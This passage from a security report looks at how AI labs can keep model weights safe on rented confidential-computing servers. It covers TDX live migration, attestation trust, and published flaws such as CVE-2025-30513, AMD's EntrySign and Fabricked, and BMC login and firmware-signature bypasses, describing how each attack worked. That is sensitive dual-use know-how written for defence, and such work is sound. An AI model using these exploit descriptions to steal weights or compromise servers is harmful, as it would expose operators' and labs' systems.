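The protected hardware at the two ends must therefore arrange the move through hypervisors that it does not trust. Each end has to attest to the other, or the operator could name a fake destination and receive the memory in readable form. The two ends also need a shared session key to encrypt the transfer, and they must guarantee that only one copy of the machine runs at a time. Otherwise, the operator could run a second copy of the lab's model without permission, or use the second copy to get around a limit on password attempts.

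Intel's design for TDX assigns the first two jobs to a migration helper, a separate confidential virtual machine that Intel calls a Migration TD. The specification and Google's review of the code, described below, set out the process:

1. The source hypervisor creates the lab's machine with a setting that marks it as migratable. It binds a migration helper to the machine before the TDX module finalizes the machine's measurements, so the helper shows up in the machine's attestation.
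2. When the operator wants to move the machine, the destination hypervisor creates an empty one with a new memory key and binds a helper to it.
3. The two helpers attest to each other and open an encrypted connection. They check both servers against a migration policy, which can require minimum firmware versions and particular processor features.
4. The TDX module on each server generates a session key for the data it will send. The helpers exchange these keys and install them for decryption at the other end.
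5. The source module encrypts the machine's fixed settings and then its memory, while the machine keeps running. The hypervisors carry the encrypted packages, and resend any page that changes after its first transfer.
6. The source module stops the machine. The hypervisors transfer the processor state and the remaining changed pages, and the source module issues a start token. It no longer allows its own copy to run.
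7. The destination module accepts the token and allows the new copy to start. Any memory still missing can follow in any order.

This process cannot produce a snapshot. Both servers have to be on during the transfer, and Intel lists saving an image for later use as "Not Supported". Intel suggests that a machine could save its own image instead, which would put the lab's software in control of the encryption.

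The process also does not move GPU memory. Intel lists the machine's memory and processor state as what moves, and its diagrams show the hypervisor detaching trusted devices before the machine pauses. The lab's software would therefore have to load the weights onto the GPUs at the destination.

### Who writes the helper and its policy

The helper program decides where the lab's machine may go, so it belongs to the lab's TCB. Intel provides a reference version, but cloud vendors can write their own (Wang, *TDX Live Migration*, 2021 presentation). TDX does not authenticate the helper program or set rules for the policy (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, 2026). It records both for attestation, and the customer must judge them.

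A lab that accepts any helper could therefore give the operator back much of the power that TDX took away. For example, the operator could write a helper that passes the session keys to its staff. The lab could insist on a strict policy and a helper whose source code it has read and whose build it can reproduce. However, Intel's examples of policy requirements cover chips, firmware and helpers, but not whose building the destination server is in.

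Intel (2025) has drafted an alternative that replaces the helper with an extension of the TDX module. The hypervisor would attach a hash of the migration policy to each machine when creating it. Nobody could change the policy afterwards, and the hash would appear in the machine's attestation. The lab would then have to trust Intel, rather than the operator, for the code that does the helper's job. It would still have to obtain the policy, decide whether it is strict enough, and check that its hash matches. The draft does not commit Intel to releasing the feature.

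### Google's review of the migration code

Migration adds a lot of code to a component that every TDX machine depends on. Version 1.5 of the TDX module introduced live migration and a way to run virtual machines inside a confidential one. That version has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, of which 8,034 define data tables and settings.

Google's engineers reviewed this version with Intel over five months in 2025, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, and published the results in February 2026. They read the module's interface functions, focusing on changes since version 1.0, and ran automated code analysis. They also built a toolkit for testing attacks on a real TDX server.

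The engineers used Google's Gemini models to look for flaws related to speculative execution, in which a processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early. A wrong prediction can leave traces of secret data in the processor's cache. The engineers ran Gemini on 97 functions in about five hours and got about 200 reports. After three days of filtering, 16 distinct code patterns remained. Intel had already fixed nine of these, five were new, and two would be exploitable only on different hardware.

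The review found five vulnerabilities:

- CVE-2025-30513 allowed a malicious hypervisor to take over a migratable machine completely.
- CVE-2025-32007 exposed up to 8 kilobytes of the TDX module's own memory through an error in how it read migration data.
- CVE-2025-27572, CVE-2025-32467 and CVE-2025-27940 could leak the module's memory through speculative execution.

Intel (2026) rated the first flaw 8.4 out of 10 for severity and the other four 5.6. The leaks are less serious because they expose small amounts of the module's memory and don't directly give access to the lab's machine. But the module sometimes maps a protected machine's memory into its own address space, and Swidowski and colleagues warn that even partial leaks can be enough to break cryptographic keys. SecurityWeek reports that the review also found 35 lesser bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements.

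Google's review did not examine the migration helper, which Google considered unfinished, so the results do not show whether the helper is safe. The review also excluded the closed code that checks the processor's configuration at startup, as well as any attacks that infer secrets from a machine's pattern of memory access.

### How a migratable machine became debuggable

TDX has a debug mode for developers, which gives the hypervisor full access to a machine's memory. Attestation shows whether debug mode is on, and a lab should never release its key to a machine that has it on. The TDX module also prevents a machine from being both migratable and debuggable. The vulnerability CVE-2025-30513 let a hypervisor get around these protections.

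The module can set up a machine by building a new one or by importing one from another server. Imports are slow, so the module sometimes pauses them to let the server handle other work. During the pause, the module still classed the destination machine as not yet set up. A malicious hypervisor could then call the routine for building new machines, which could turn on the debug setting and leave it on even if the routine then failed. When the import resumed, the module did not recheck the settings it had already approved.

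The hypervisor could then read the session key for the migration and decrypt everything the source server sent. The lab's earlier attestation check would not have helped, because the machine was correctly configured when the lab released its key. Google's engineers extracted the session key this way on real hardware.

The operator needed only one server. It could start a migration with that server as both source and destination, leave it unfinished, and read the lab's memory while the machine kept running. In the running example, that memory includes the GPU session keys and, during loading, the weights.

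Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state that records when an import has started. The module now blocks the building routine on a machine in that state. Intel distributed the fixes for all five vulnerabilities between September and December 2025 and disclosed them on February 10, 2026. It delayed disclosure because cloud operators need months to test a new module and customers need time to update their attestation policies.

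A lab that had refused migration from the start would have been safe from this flaw before anyone reported it. Google says it has never enabled live migration for TDX machines in production. Customers can confirm this themselves, because each machine's attestation shows whether it is migratable.

### NVIDIA's confidential mode

NVIDIA avoids the problem by supporting neither checkpointing (saving a GPU program's state so that it can restart later) nor live migration in confidential mode, according to a reply in *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a thread on its developer forum. A user had asked why a checkpoint attempt failed in that mode. The reply explained that a malicious infrastructure owner could migrate a customer's data "to a machine THEY own". NVIDIA was still investigating whether to add migration.

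Attestation alone would not remove this danger. A thief could buy a genuine server with the right processors, GPUs and firmware, and it would produce valid attestation statements. Once the lab's virtual machine had moved to that server, the thief could attack the hardware with no guards present and no time limit.

For now, a lab that uses NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't have to worry about the operator suspending or migrating the weights in GPU memory. NVIDIA could add support for these features in a later release, so the lab should check new driver and firmware versions for them before its key service accepts those versions.

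### Refusing migration

The lab's key service can refuse to release the key to a TDX machine if the attestation shows that the machine is migratable. If the machine is not migratable, the TDX module blocks any attempt to export it. The lab then has to trust Intel, rather than the operator, to enforce the setting. With an ordinary virtual machine, the lab can ask for a ban on migration in its contract but has no technical way to check that the operator complies.

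The main drawback is lower availability, because the operator has to stop the lab's machine for server maintenance that would normally involve moving the machine. If the machine is serving a model, the lab can start another copy elsewhere first. Transfer speeds measured on Blackwell suggest that loading the example's weights takes less than a minute. A training run has to go back to its last checkpoint if the machine stops without warning.

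The TDX module still contains the migration code when a lab refuses migration for its own machine. An attacker who controls the server can create a separate migratable machine and use it to exploit flaws such as CVE-2025-32007. Swidowski and colleagues therefore recommend that Intel add a way to disable unused features for a whole server and show in attestation that they are disabled. Labs have good reason to push for this, because each new feature otherwise enlarges their TCB even if they don't use it.

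When a virtual machine migrates, TDX has no way to notify the software inside it that the underlying firmware has changed. A lab that allows migration would need to request fresh attestation regularly, and it might still learn too late that its machine had run on a vulnerable server.

### Encrypting the lab's own checkpoints

A lab can also replace the operator's snapshots with its own checkpoints. The lab's software saves the weights and the other data needed to resume training, then encrypts the file before sending it to the operator's storage. The lab can restart on any server that passes its attestation check, so it has little need for the hypervisor's snapshot function.

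This works only if the virtual machine's memory is also protected. Otherwise the hypervisor can read the key or the weights before encryption.

Encryption also doesn't stop the operator from returning an old checkpoint in place of the latest one. The old file would decrypt correctly and carry a valid signature. A lab that resumed from it could lose days of training or bring back a model version it had withdrawn for safety reasons. To prevent this, the lab has to record the latest checkpoint's number and hash where the operator cannot alter them.

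### Leasing bare metal

A leased bare-metal server has no operator hypervisor that could read memory, take snapshots or migrate machines, so the lab does not need to trust one. If the lab wants these functions, it can run its own hypervisor and decide who may use them.

On bare metal, the operator usually still controls the BMC and the firmware, and memory isn't encrypted automatically. A lab that leases an entire server to avoid the hypervisor may therefore still want confidential computing to protect against the layers below it. Using bare metal and confidential computing together leaves the operator fewer ways to attack than using either alone.

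### Scattering weights in memory

CloakLM instead makes copied GPU memory hard to use. Serving software normally places each layer's weights in continuous stretches of memory, so a thief can work out where one layer ends and the next begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their weights across the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte pages. It can reshuffle the pages while the model runs, and it fills idle PCIe capacity with meaningless traffic to slow copying.

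Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reduced the share of memory laid out continuously from 91 percent to 2 percent. They also tried to rebuild models from copied GPU memory by testing different page orders until the output was correct. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time when it was used. Each reshuffle took 1.6 to 3 seconds, and reshuffling every 1,000 rounds of inference had a negligible effect on speed.

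These results cover attackers who rely on the usual memory layout. A more sophisticated attacker might sort the pages by statistical patterns in the weights, which would be much faster than trying every order. The test of spying on PCIe traffic used a software simulation because the real attack needs special hardware. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

For a lab that distrusts its operator, the bigger limitation is that CloakLM relies on the server's operating system and hypervisor being trustworthy. A malicious hypervisor could read the map that shows where each page belongs. With a virtual GPU, it would not need the map, because a snapshot or migration copies the whole machine in working order. CloakLM may hinder a thief who can tap the PCIe connection or copy GPU memory from outside the serving machine, but the lab must still trust the hypervisor.

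## Attestation and the chip vendor

When a server's attestation verifies, the lab's key service releases the key to the weights. This verification shows only that someone holding a signing key certified by the chip vendor recently signed a list of hashes and version numbers, and that the list matches one the lab accepts. The lab also assumes that only a genuine chip holds the signing key, that the chip measured its own firmware accurately, and that firmware with those hashes protects memory as the vendor promises. Attestation can't test these assumptions, because each depends on the vendor.

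### From a fused secret to a verdict

Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA burns a unique secret device identity key into fuses on each GPU during manufacture. NVIDIA also issues a certificate that ties the matching public key to a genuine GPU. Each time the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from a fused secret and hashes of its firmware. It uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, which it then uses to sign its attestation report. Altered firmware leads to a different attestation key, so it cannot sign reports with the original firmware's key.

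The checking software sends the GPU a random number to include in its report, so that nobody can replay an old report. It then follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The 64 hashes in the report must then match NVIDIA's signed reference list.

Processors work similarly, according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*. An Intel processor derives a certification key from its fused secrets. A small protected program called the quoting enclave then creates an attestation key, and the certification key signs it. The enclave runs under SGX, Intel's older technology for shielding single programs. On AMD chips, the security processor signs the report directly with a key specific to that chip.

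### Four things the lab relies on

The lab depends on four parts of this chain, and each can fail while the others work:

- **The device key.** Anyone who extracts it can sign false reports on any computer, and researchers have extracted such keys by physical attack.
- **The vendor's certificate authority.** Whoever controls it can certify a chip that doesn't exist. Fortanix, a security company, notes that Intel uses a single root for both SGX and TDX, and that this root also underlies the signed list of insecure versions.
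- **The reference values.** These are the hashes and versions that count as good. If they are wrong or out of date, a genuine chip can honestly report flawed firmware and still pass.
- **The verifying service.** It compares the evidence with the reference values and signs the result. Whoever controls it can approve a server that has no protected hardware at all.

Reference values can also be too strict. In 2025, Intel's data listed a BIOS update as required for some servers that needed only a simpler microcode update. The error threatened availability rather than secrecy, and Scott_R_Intel acknowledged it on Intel's forum in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*.

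### The verifiers in late 2026

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service checks GPU evidence and returns a signed token. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* describes this option as the most secure. The service adds no new company to the TCB, since NVIDIA already controls the certificates and reference values, but it adds another signing key that NVIDIA could lose.

Intel Trust Authority is free, and Intel promotes it as independent of cloud providers. According to Intel (2026), it checks TDX evidence itself and forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA. Intel can instead run NVIDIA's checks on a local verifier, but this still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data.

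Google Cloud Attestation collects certificates and other endorsements from the chip vendors, then applies reference values and policies that Google Cloud maintains. Microsoft Azure Attestation lets customers write their own policies. It runs its critical steps inside an SGX enclave to keep Microsoft "operationally out" of the TCB, as Microsoft puts it.

A lab can also run its own verifier. Schambach and colleagues used Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker, to check their confidential virtual machine. But NVIDIA tells customers to configure Trustee to send GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service, so a lab that follows these instructions runs only part of the check itself. It could run the rest too, because NVIDIA's reference values for GPUs, switches and network cards are publicly downloadable, according to a wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body.

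The last column of this table assumes that the lab uses Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and so already trusts both vendors.

| Verifier | Run by | Rules it applies | Added to the TCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's reference values | No new company |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel | Intel's and NVIDIA's reference values | No new company |
| Google Cloud Attestation | Google | Google's reference values and policies | Google |
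| Microsoft Azure Attestation | Microsoft, in an SGX enclave | The customer's policy, in Microsoft's code | Microsoft's code and code-signing key |
| Trustee | The lab | The lab's policy, using vendors' lists | No new company |

### When the operator checks its own servers

Suppose a lab rents servers from a cloud provider and its key service accepts tokens from that provider's verifier. A rogue employee who controls the verifier's signing key could start an ordinary virtual machine and sign a token that describes it as confidential. The lab's key service would accept the valid signature and release the weights key, which the hypervisor could then read from the machine's unencrypted memory. The lab would still have to trust the provider, despite having paid for confidential hardware. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, rightly calls this arrangement circular and recommends an independent verifier.

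Microsoft's enclave makes this attack harder. The certificate for its tokens includes evidence that the service runs inside SGX, which customers can check. They can also compare the MRSIGNER value in that evidence with the one Microsoft provides through a support request. However, MRSIGNER identifies only the key that signed the enclave's code, so it would still match if Microsoft signed altered code with the same key. The enclave therefore protects customers better against a rogue administrator than against Microsoft itself. Microsoft offers the source code to government customers, according to its guide to attestation solutions.

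An operator can also influence the evidence a verifier receives. On Google's SEV-SNP machines, AMD's hardware measures only the initial launch, including the virtual firmware. A virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip, stores the measurements of the bootloader, kernel and later programs. Google's hypervisor manages it, so a lab that relies on the virtual TPM trusts Google to report which kernel is running. On Google's TDX machines, Intel's module stores all these measurements, so the lab can ignore the virtual TPM.

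Azure puts its virtual TPM inside the confidential machine, in a software layer that Microsoft builds. The hardware report includes a measurement of this layer, as Microsoft explains, so the lab can detect unauthorized changes to it. The lab still has to trust the software Microsoft intended to run there.

### Flawed firmware that still passes

Vendors revoke a certificate when they learn that its key has leaked. To deal with flawed firmware, they instead give every component a security version number and raise it when they fix a serious flaw. The number appears in the attestation, so a verifier can reject old versions. It also prevents downgrades, because an Intel processor refuses to load microcode with a lower number than the microcode already running.

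Intel calls the wider process TCB recovery. Intel publishes the fix and new reference data, operators install the fix, and verifiers that use the new data stop treating unpatched servers as up to date. Intel says that after it stops servicing a processor, checks against its reference data will eventually stop producing any positive result for that processor.

Intel releases the new data at public disclosure to verifiers that request "early" data. Verifiers that request "standard" data, the default, get it 12 months later, as Scott_R_Intel told customers in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*.

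For the five TDX flaws that Google found in 2025, for example, Intel released the early data on February 10, 2026, and will change the default data on February 10, 2027, according to its *Platform Security Guidance*. In December 2026, a verifier on default settings can therefore still rate a server as up to date even though a malicious hypervisor could use a published flaw to take over a migratable machine on it.

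Intel's delay gives operators time to update large fleets. A lab protecting valuable weights should still request the early data, and its contract should require the operator to update promptly. Without those updates, the lab might find that none of its rented servers pass attestation.

Early data doesn't help before a flaw is disclosed. Swidowski and colleagues report that the TDX flaws were present in the latest production release when Google examined it. A server with every available update would therefore have passed any verifier's checks despite having them. The team found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against Google's customers.

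### AMD's microcode signature flaw

AMD processors are supposed to load only microcode that AMD has signed. Without this check, an operator could change how the processor executes instructions and defeat SEV-SNP. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that they had broken the check. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, is one of two known together as EntrySign.

A digital signature normally covers a short hash of a file, so it must be infeasible to create another file with the same hash. AMD computed its hash with CMAC, a function that parties who share a secret key use to authenticate messages. Anyone who knows the key can adjust a different file until its hash matches.

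Every AMD Zen processor needed the CMAC key to check microcode, so extracting it from one chip would expose every chip that shared it. Google's researchers found that the key in an old Zen 1 chip was an example key from a US government standards document, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. They forged public keys that matched the hash of AMD's real one and created altered microcode that passed verification with a genuine AMD signature. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation at length.

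Nobody had to steal AMD's private signing key, so a lab that trusts a chip vendor depends on both the vendor to keep its keys secret and the check built into every chip to work.

A flaw in AMD's EPYC server processors, from the 7001 series to the 9005 series, let an attacker with administrator access to the server load malicious microcode. A malicious operator has that access. AMD says such microcode could destroy the secrecy and integrity of a machine running under SEV-SNP.

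AMD sent customers a fix in December 2024, and AMD and Google disclosed the flaw on February 3, 2025, 131 days after Google reported it. News of the flaw had leaked in January, when the computer maker ASUS mentioned the patch on a download page. Google published details and tools on March 5. AMD added the 9005 series to its list of affected products only on April 7, with a fix planned for that month.

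The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function and puts the new check in place before the main processor cores can load microcode. Server makers distribute it in a BIOS update, as Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* notes.

AMD also made the fix visible in attestation, so a lab can now refuse servers that lack the fix. Before then, a lab could not require a safe version, because none existed. A genuine AMD chip running malicious microcode could have presented valid certificates and acceptable version numbers, and the lab would have released its key.

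### What a vendor could do with its keys

Someone who controlled a vendor's signing keys could cause similar damage without finding a flaw. What they could do depends on the key:

| Signing key | What its holder could do |
|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Certify an ordinary computer as a protected chip |
| Firmware or microcode | Make genuine chips run code that leaks memory or reports false measurements |
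| Reference values | List malicious or outdated firmware as good |
| Verifier tokens | Approve a server without any evidence |

None of these keys decrypts the weights. An attacker with a key also needs the encrypted weights and either a way to present a false server to the lab's key service or a way to install firmware on the lab's real server. The operator has this access, but the chip vendor usually doesn't. Moving trust from the operator to the vendor improves security because a theft would then normally require both a vendor key and access to the operator's systems. This benefit is lost if the vendor is also the operator.

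The danger also depends on how the keys are misused. A vendor that discovers a key has been stolen can revoke it and issue new firmware, but a malicious vendor has no reason to do so. A government could also order a vendor to sign special firmware for one customer's servers and keep the order secret, which might prevent the vendor from warning the lab or revoking anything. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so buying from several of them does little to protect a lab that fears a US order. A US lab worried mainly about foreign spies has more to fear from theft or a planted employee than from such an order.

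Vendors can also withdraw attestation services. Intel shut down an older SGX attestation service on April 2, 2025, after recommending that customers move to its newer options. A lab that missed the deadline could have lost the ability to release keys, though the shutdown would not have exposed its weights.

### How far a lab can check the vendor

If the lab runs the whole verifier itself, it no longer has to trust anyone else's verification service. It may still need the operator's help to obtain certificates, since cloud providers keep local copies. This is a minor problem for secrecy because the operator can withhold the certificates but cannot forge the vendors' signatures on them.

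Pinning, which means accepting only chosen firmware versions, limits the vendor's power further. Listing exact hashes restricts the cluster to firmware the lab has already approved, whereas setting a minimum security version is weak against the vendor because it allows any later firmware the vendor signs. Exact hashes can be checked with NVIDIA's GPU reports and with TDX, whose attestation includes a measurement of the TDX module, as *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes. For the microcode flaw, AMD tells customers to check version numbers, but a vendor could give a malicious build the same number.

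Exact pinning requires continuous work because each time a vendor issues an urgent fix, the lab must approve the new hashes quickly or keep running flawed firmware. Much of the firmware is also closed-source, so the lab may be able to confirm that it hasn't changed but not that it is safe. And pinning relies on the lowest layer of the chip to measure everything above it correctly.

A transparency log would make secret firmware versions harder to use. Apple publishes every production build of its Private Cloud Compute servers in such a log, and users' devices connect only to servers whose measurements match it, according to Unmitigated Risk. If chip vendors logged their firmware the same way, a lab could refuse any build that wasn't in the log. A vendor could still sign a malicious build for one customer, but it would have to publish evidence of the build in the log. Somebody would still have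 to examine the entries to notice the attack.

Firmware logs don't protect against false certificates. To guard against them, the lab could record the public identity keys of the GPUs it rents and release weights only to those GPUs. A newly certified fake would then not receive the weights, unless the vendor had kept copies of the real GPUs' secrets. The lab would also need a trustworthy way to collect the keys, which is difficult when the operator receives and installs the hardware.

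Together, these measures can remove the outside verifying service from the TCB and let the lab control the reference values. The lab then needs to trust the chip vendor less, but it still relies on the vendor's hardware, the boot code fixed in the chip, and the vendor's handling of the fused secrets.

### Two vendors, "and" or "or"

Intel recommends that customers check evidence from both the processor and the GPU. A lab should do so, because a GPU report alone doesn't show that the virtual machine controlling the GPU is protected. But even if a lab requires evidence from both vendors, an attacker may need to defeat only one of them.

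An attacker who can forge Intel's evidence can set up an unprotected machine that looks like a confidential one, connect a genuine NVIDIA GPU and pass on its genuine report. Both reports pass verification, so the lab's key arrives in memory that the attacker can read. If the attacker can forge NVIDIA's evidence instead, a genuine confidential machine will send the weights to a fake GPU. The weights pass through both chips in readable form, so breaking either vendor's protection is enough to expose them.

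If each vendor had an independent 1 percent chance of such a failure in a given year, the chance that at least one failed would be 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent, and the chance that both failed would be 0.01², or 0.01 percent. With today's combined attestation, the lab faces the 1.99 percent risk.

Two checks give the much lower figure only if an attacker must defeat both to reach the same secret. A lab could require approval from both Intel Trust Authority and its own verifier, so corrupting one would not be enough. But if Intel's root key were stolen, both would accept a certificate made with it, so this protects against a bad verifier but not a compromised vendor. NVIDIA's start-up process has a similar limit. On some boards, according to Gu and colleagues, a Microchip security chip and the GPU's own boot code both check the GPU's first firmware. A flaw in one check might not be enough to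 load altered firmware, but a stolen NVIDIA signing key would probably satisfy both.

A lab could come closer to requiring a thief to break two vendors' protections by splitting the model's layers between two groups of servers, each with chips from a different vendor. Breaking one vendor's protection would then expose only part of the model, though that part might still be valuable to a thief. The lab would also have to support two hardware platforms and constantly move data between them.

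A more practical goal is to reduce the number of vendors that handle readable weights. A design like Ascend-CC keeps the main processor out of the TCB for secrecy, so the lab depends on one vendor instead of two.

Requiring evidence from both vendors reduces availability. Intel warns that Trust Authority will not issue a combined token if NVIDIA's remote service is unavailable. Servers that have already loaded the weights can keep running during an outage, but the lab may be unable to start new servers or restart any that fail.

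## Host firmware and its update pipeline

A rented AI server runs firmware from several companies, and attestation covers only some of it. The rest includes the BIOS, which is the first code to run on the main processor, and the firmware of the BMC, which can control the server even when the server is switched off. The operator installs all of this firmware, except under colocation.

### The firmware on one server

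| Firmware | Who writes and signs it | What it can reach | Status in confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | Server or board maker, using start-up code from the processor vendor | Processor settings, some memory routing, and all software that starts later | Hostile |
| BMC firmware | Server maker, often using another company's code | Power, console, boot media and BIOS settings; on some models, the server's memory | Hostile |
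| Network card firmware | Card vendor | All traffic through the card, and any memory the server lets it access | Hostile |
| Drive firmware | Drive maker | Everything on the drive | Hostile |
| Microcode | Intel or AMD | Every instruction the processor runs | Trusted |
| TDX module and its loaders, or AMD's security processor firmware | Intel or AMD | Memory keys and page ownership | Trusted |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | The readable weights in GPU memory | Trusted |

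Drive firmware is the easiest to deal with, because a lab that encrypts its files before storing them no longer has to trust the drive to keep them secret. Encryption also protects ordinary network traffic. But in large training runs without confidential computing, network card firmware can usually reach the weights in GPU memory.

On AMD servers, AMD writes the part of the BIOS that sets up the processor and memory, and the board maker writes the rest (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, *FABRICKED*, 2026). The BIOS file also contains AMD's security processor firmware, which AMD signs separately. Some boards have a chip that allows only the board maker's signed BIOS to start, but SEV-SNP does not check whether a board has one. Large cloud providers often design their own boards, so the operator may also be the board maker.

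The BMC has its own processor, memory and operating system. It starts before the server and keeps running after the server shuts down, according to *Lights Out*, Moore's (2026) survey of BMC security. On one HPE model, the BMC can read and write a 16-megabyte window of the server's memory without the server's operating system detecting it. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, NVIDIA's security team reports finding 18 flaws in a widely used BMC package and building nine working attacks. From the BMC, the team logged in to the server without a password. It also changed settings on the chip that stores the BIOS, which let it turn off Secure Boot, the check that only signed software starts.

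A server can have more than one BMC. Many AI servers include a data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processors and operating system. NVIDIA's *Overview* of its server-management software shows that NVIDIA's DPUs have their own BMCs.

### Hostile and trusted firmware

TDX is designed to withstand a hostile BIOS, including BIOS code that keeps running beneath the operating system in a processor mode called system management mode. On an ordinary server, that code can read the weights as they load, but TDX should deny it access to a confidential virtual machine's memory.

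The processor still has to confirm that the hostile BIOS has configured it correctly. On Intel processors, a routine called MCHECK does this as part of a microcode update. According to Swidowski and colleagues, MCHECK checks the memory layout and confirms that all cores have compatible features. One loader then verifies a second loader, which verifies and loads the TDX module. On AMD processors, the security processor checks the BIOS's work.

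A lab that uses confidential computing therefore replaces trust in the BIOS with trust in the vendor code that checks it. If that code misses a problem, the BIOS can put the weights at risk again.

### How a malicious BIOS defeated SEV-SNP

Schlüter and colleagues found such a gap in AMD's checks (CVE-2025-54510) and named their attack Fabricked. An AMD server processor consists of several small chips joined by an internal network. Routing rules in this network send each request either to ordinary memory or to a device. The security processor sets the rules for memory, and the BIOS then sets the rules for devices. Afterwards, the BIOS should signal the security processor to lock the rules.

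The researchers altered a BIOS so that it never requested a lock on the device rules, and the security processor did not check whether it had. Their malicious hypervisor could then change those rules just before the security processor set up the table that records who owns each page of memory. The network applied the device rules first when handling the security processor's requests, so the processor's writes never reached memory. The setup appeared to succeed, but the table still contained whatever the hypervisor had put there.

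With control of the table, the hypervisor could switch a confidential machine into debug mode after the machine had passed attestation, then read and change all of its memory. The hypervisor had to overwrite an encrypted setting blindly, so each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working, but the machine could not detect failed attempts. Over 1,006 trials, the attack took an average of 1.6 milliseconds. In a second attack, the researchers started an altered machine and replaced its recorded hash with that of a genuine one, and the altered machine passed attestation every time.

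As with the TDX migration flaw, an attacker could have reached the weights this way. The lab would have had no warning, because an SEV-SNP report does not show which BIOS the server is running.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and mentions only a loss of integrity. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* also list a loss of confidentiality, which fits the experiments better. AMD says the flaw affects some products based on Zen 5, its newest server design, but its list of fixes also includes three older processor series. A lab that relied on AMD's summary could easily have given the update too little priority.

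Nobody outside Intel knows whether TDX has a similar gap. Schlüter and colleagues could not test it because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. An earlier Google review considered a malicious BIOS and found no weakness, but the reviewers complained that they lacked specifications and source code. On both companies' processors, the BIOS is best classed as "narrowed" for secrecy but "remaining" for availability, since a malicious BIOS can always refuse to start the server.

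### One update, from AMD to the server

The researchers reported Fabricked to AMD on August 3, 2025. The fix then had to pass through several companies before it could protect a lab:

1. **AMD changed the security processor's firmware, built it and signed it.** Anyone who altered the code before this point would have obtained a genuine AMD signature on it.
2. **AMD released the firmware to board and server makers.** It did so between November 26 and December 15, 2025, depending on the processor series. Each maker had to merge it into a BIOS update for each product. A maker could delay that work or alter its own part of the BIOS.
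3. **The operator tested the update and installed it.** An operator could withhold the update, or install it together with a BIOS of its own.
4. **The server restarted and reported the new version.** The lab could now raise the minimum version that its key service accepts. If the operator later rolled the firmware back, the lab would find out only by requesting fresh attestation.

AMD published the flaw on April 14, 2026, 139 days after releasing the first fix. That day, Google Cloud announced that it had already protected its SEV-SNP machines and that customers did not need to act.

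This order makes sense against outside attackers, but SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from the operator. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that cloud providers have to hear about a flaw before their customers do, even though the providers may be the attackers. A dishonest employee at an operator could have compared the old and new firmware, found the flaw and used it on servers that still lacked the fix. Labs would have had no reason yet to reject those servers.

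### The MegaRAC login bypass

Outsiders can also attack host firmware if they can get past the BMC's login. The firmware company AMI sells BMC software called MegaRAC to server makers. *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes a MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, that let anyone who could connect to the management interface create an administrator account without logging in. Eclypsium gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 for BMCs exposed to the internet.

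MegaRAC can accept requests without a password if they come from the server it manages. It checked this using an address in the request itself, which a remote sender could forge.

Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on an HPE Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server, and in emulated firmware for an Asus server. It estimated that AMI's flaws affect more than a dozen manufacturers. An attacker could use the new account to install altered firmware, damage the hardware, or force every vulnerable server on the same management network to restart endlessly. About 1,000 potentially vulnerable BMCs were reachable from the public internet.

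When Eclypsium published its findings, it knew of no attacks. On June 25, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives July 16 as the deadline for US federal agencies to fix it.

That left three weeks for a slow process in which AMI sends its patches to server makers, the server makers build and publish their own updates, and operators take each server offline to install them. A lab renting the server can't install the patch itself, and the attestation from its confidential VM doesn't show which firmware version the BMC is running.

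Attackers may also know this software unusually well. Eclypsium found earlier MegaRAC flaws by analyzing data leaked in a ransomware attack on the supply chain, and criminals could study the same data.

### Supermicro's image check

The MegaRAC flaw lets an outsider become a BMC administrator. Separate flaws in Supermicro BMCs let an administrator install firmware that Supermicro never approved.

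A Supermicro BMC checks a digital signature before it installs an update. A table inside the update file lists which parts the signature covers, and the BMC did not check that table strictly enough. Researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, moved genuine parts of the firmware to unused space in the file and edited the table to point to them. They then put their own code where the genuine parts had been. The BMC checked the genuine parts, found a valid signature and installed the researchers' code.

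Supermicro needed three attempts to fix this. It patched the first flaw in January 2025, but Binarly bypassed the patch. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) disclosed the bypass that September as CVE-2025-7937, along with CVE-2025-6198, a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Binarly then bypassed the fixes for both, and Supermicro issued a third round in January 2026. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that the last bypass worked on one board even with the BMC's hardware root of trust turned on.

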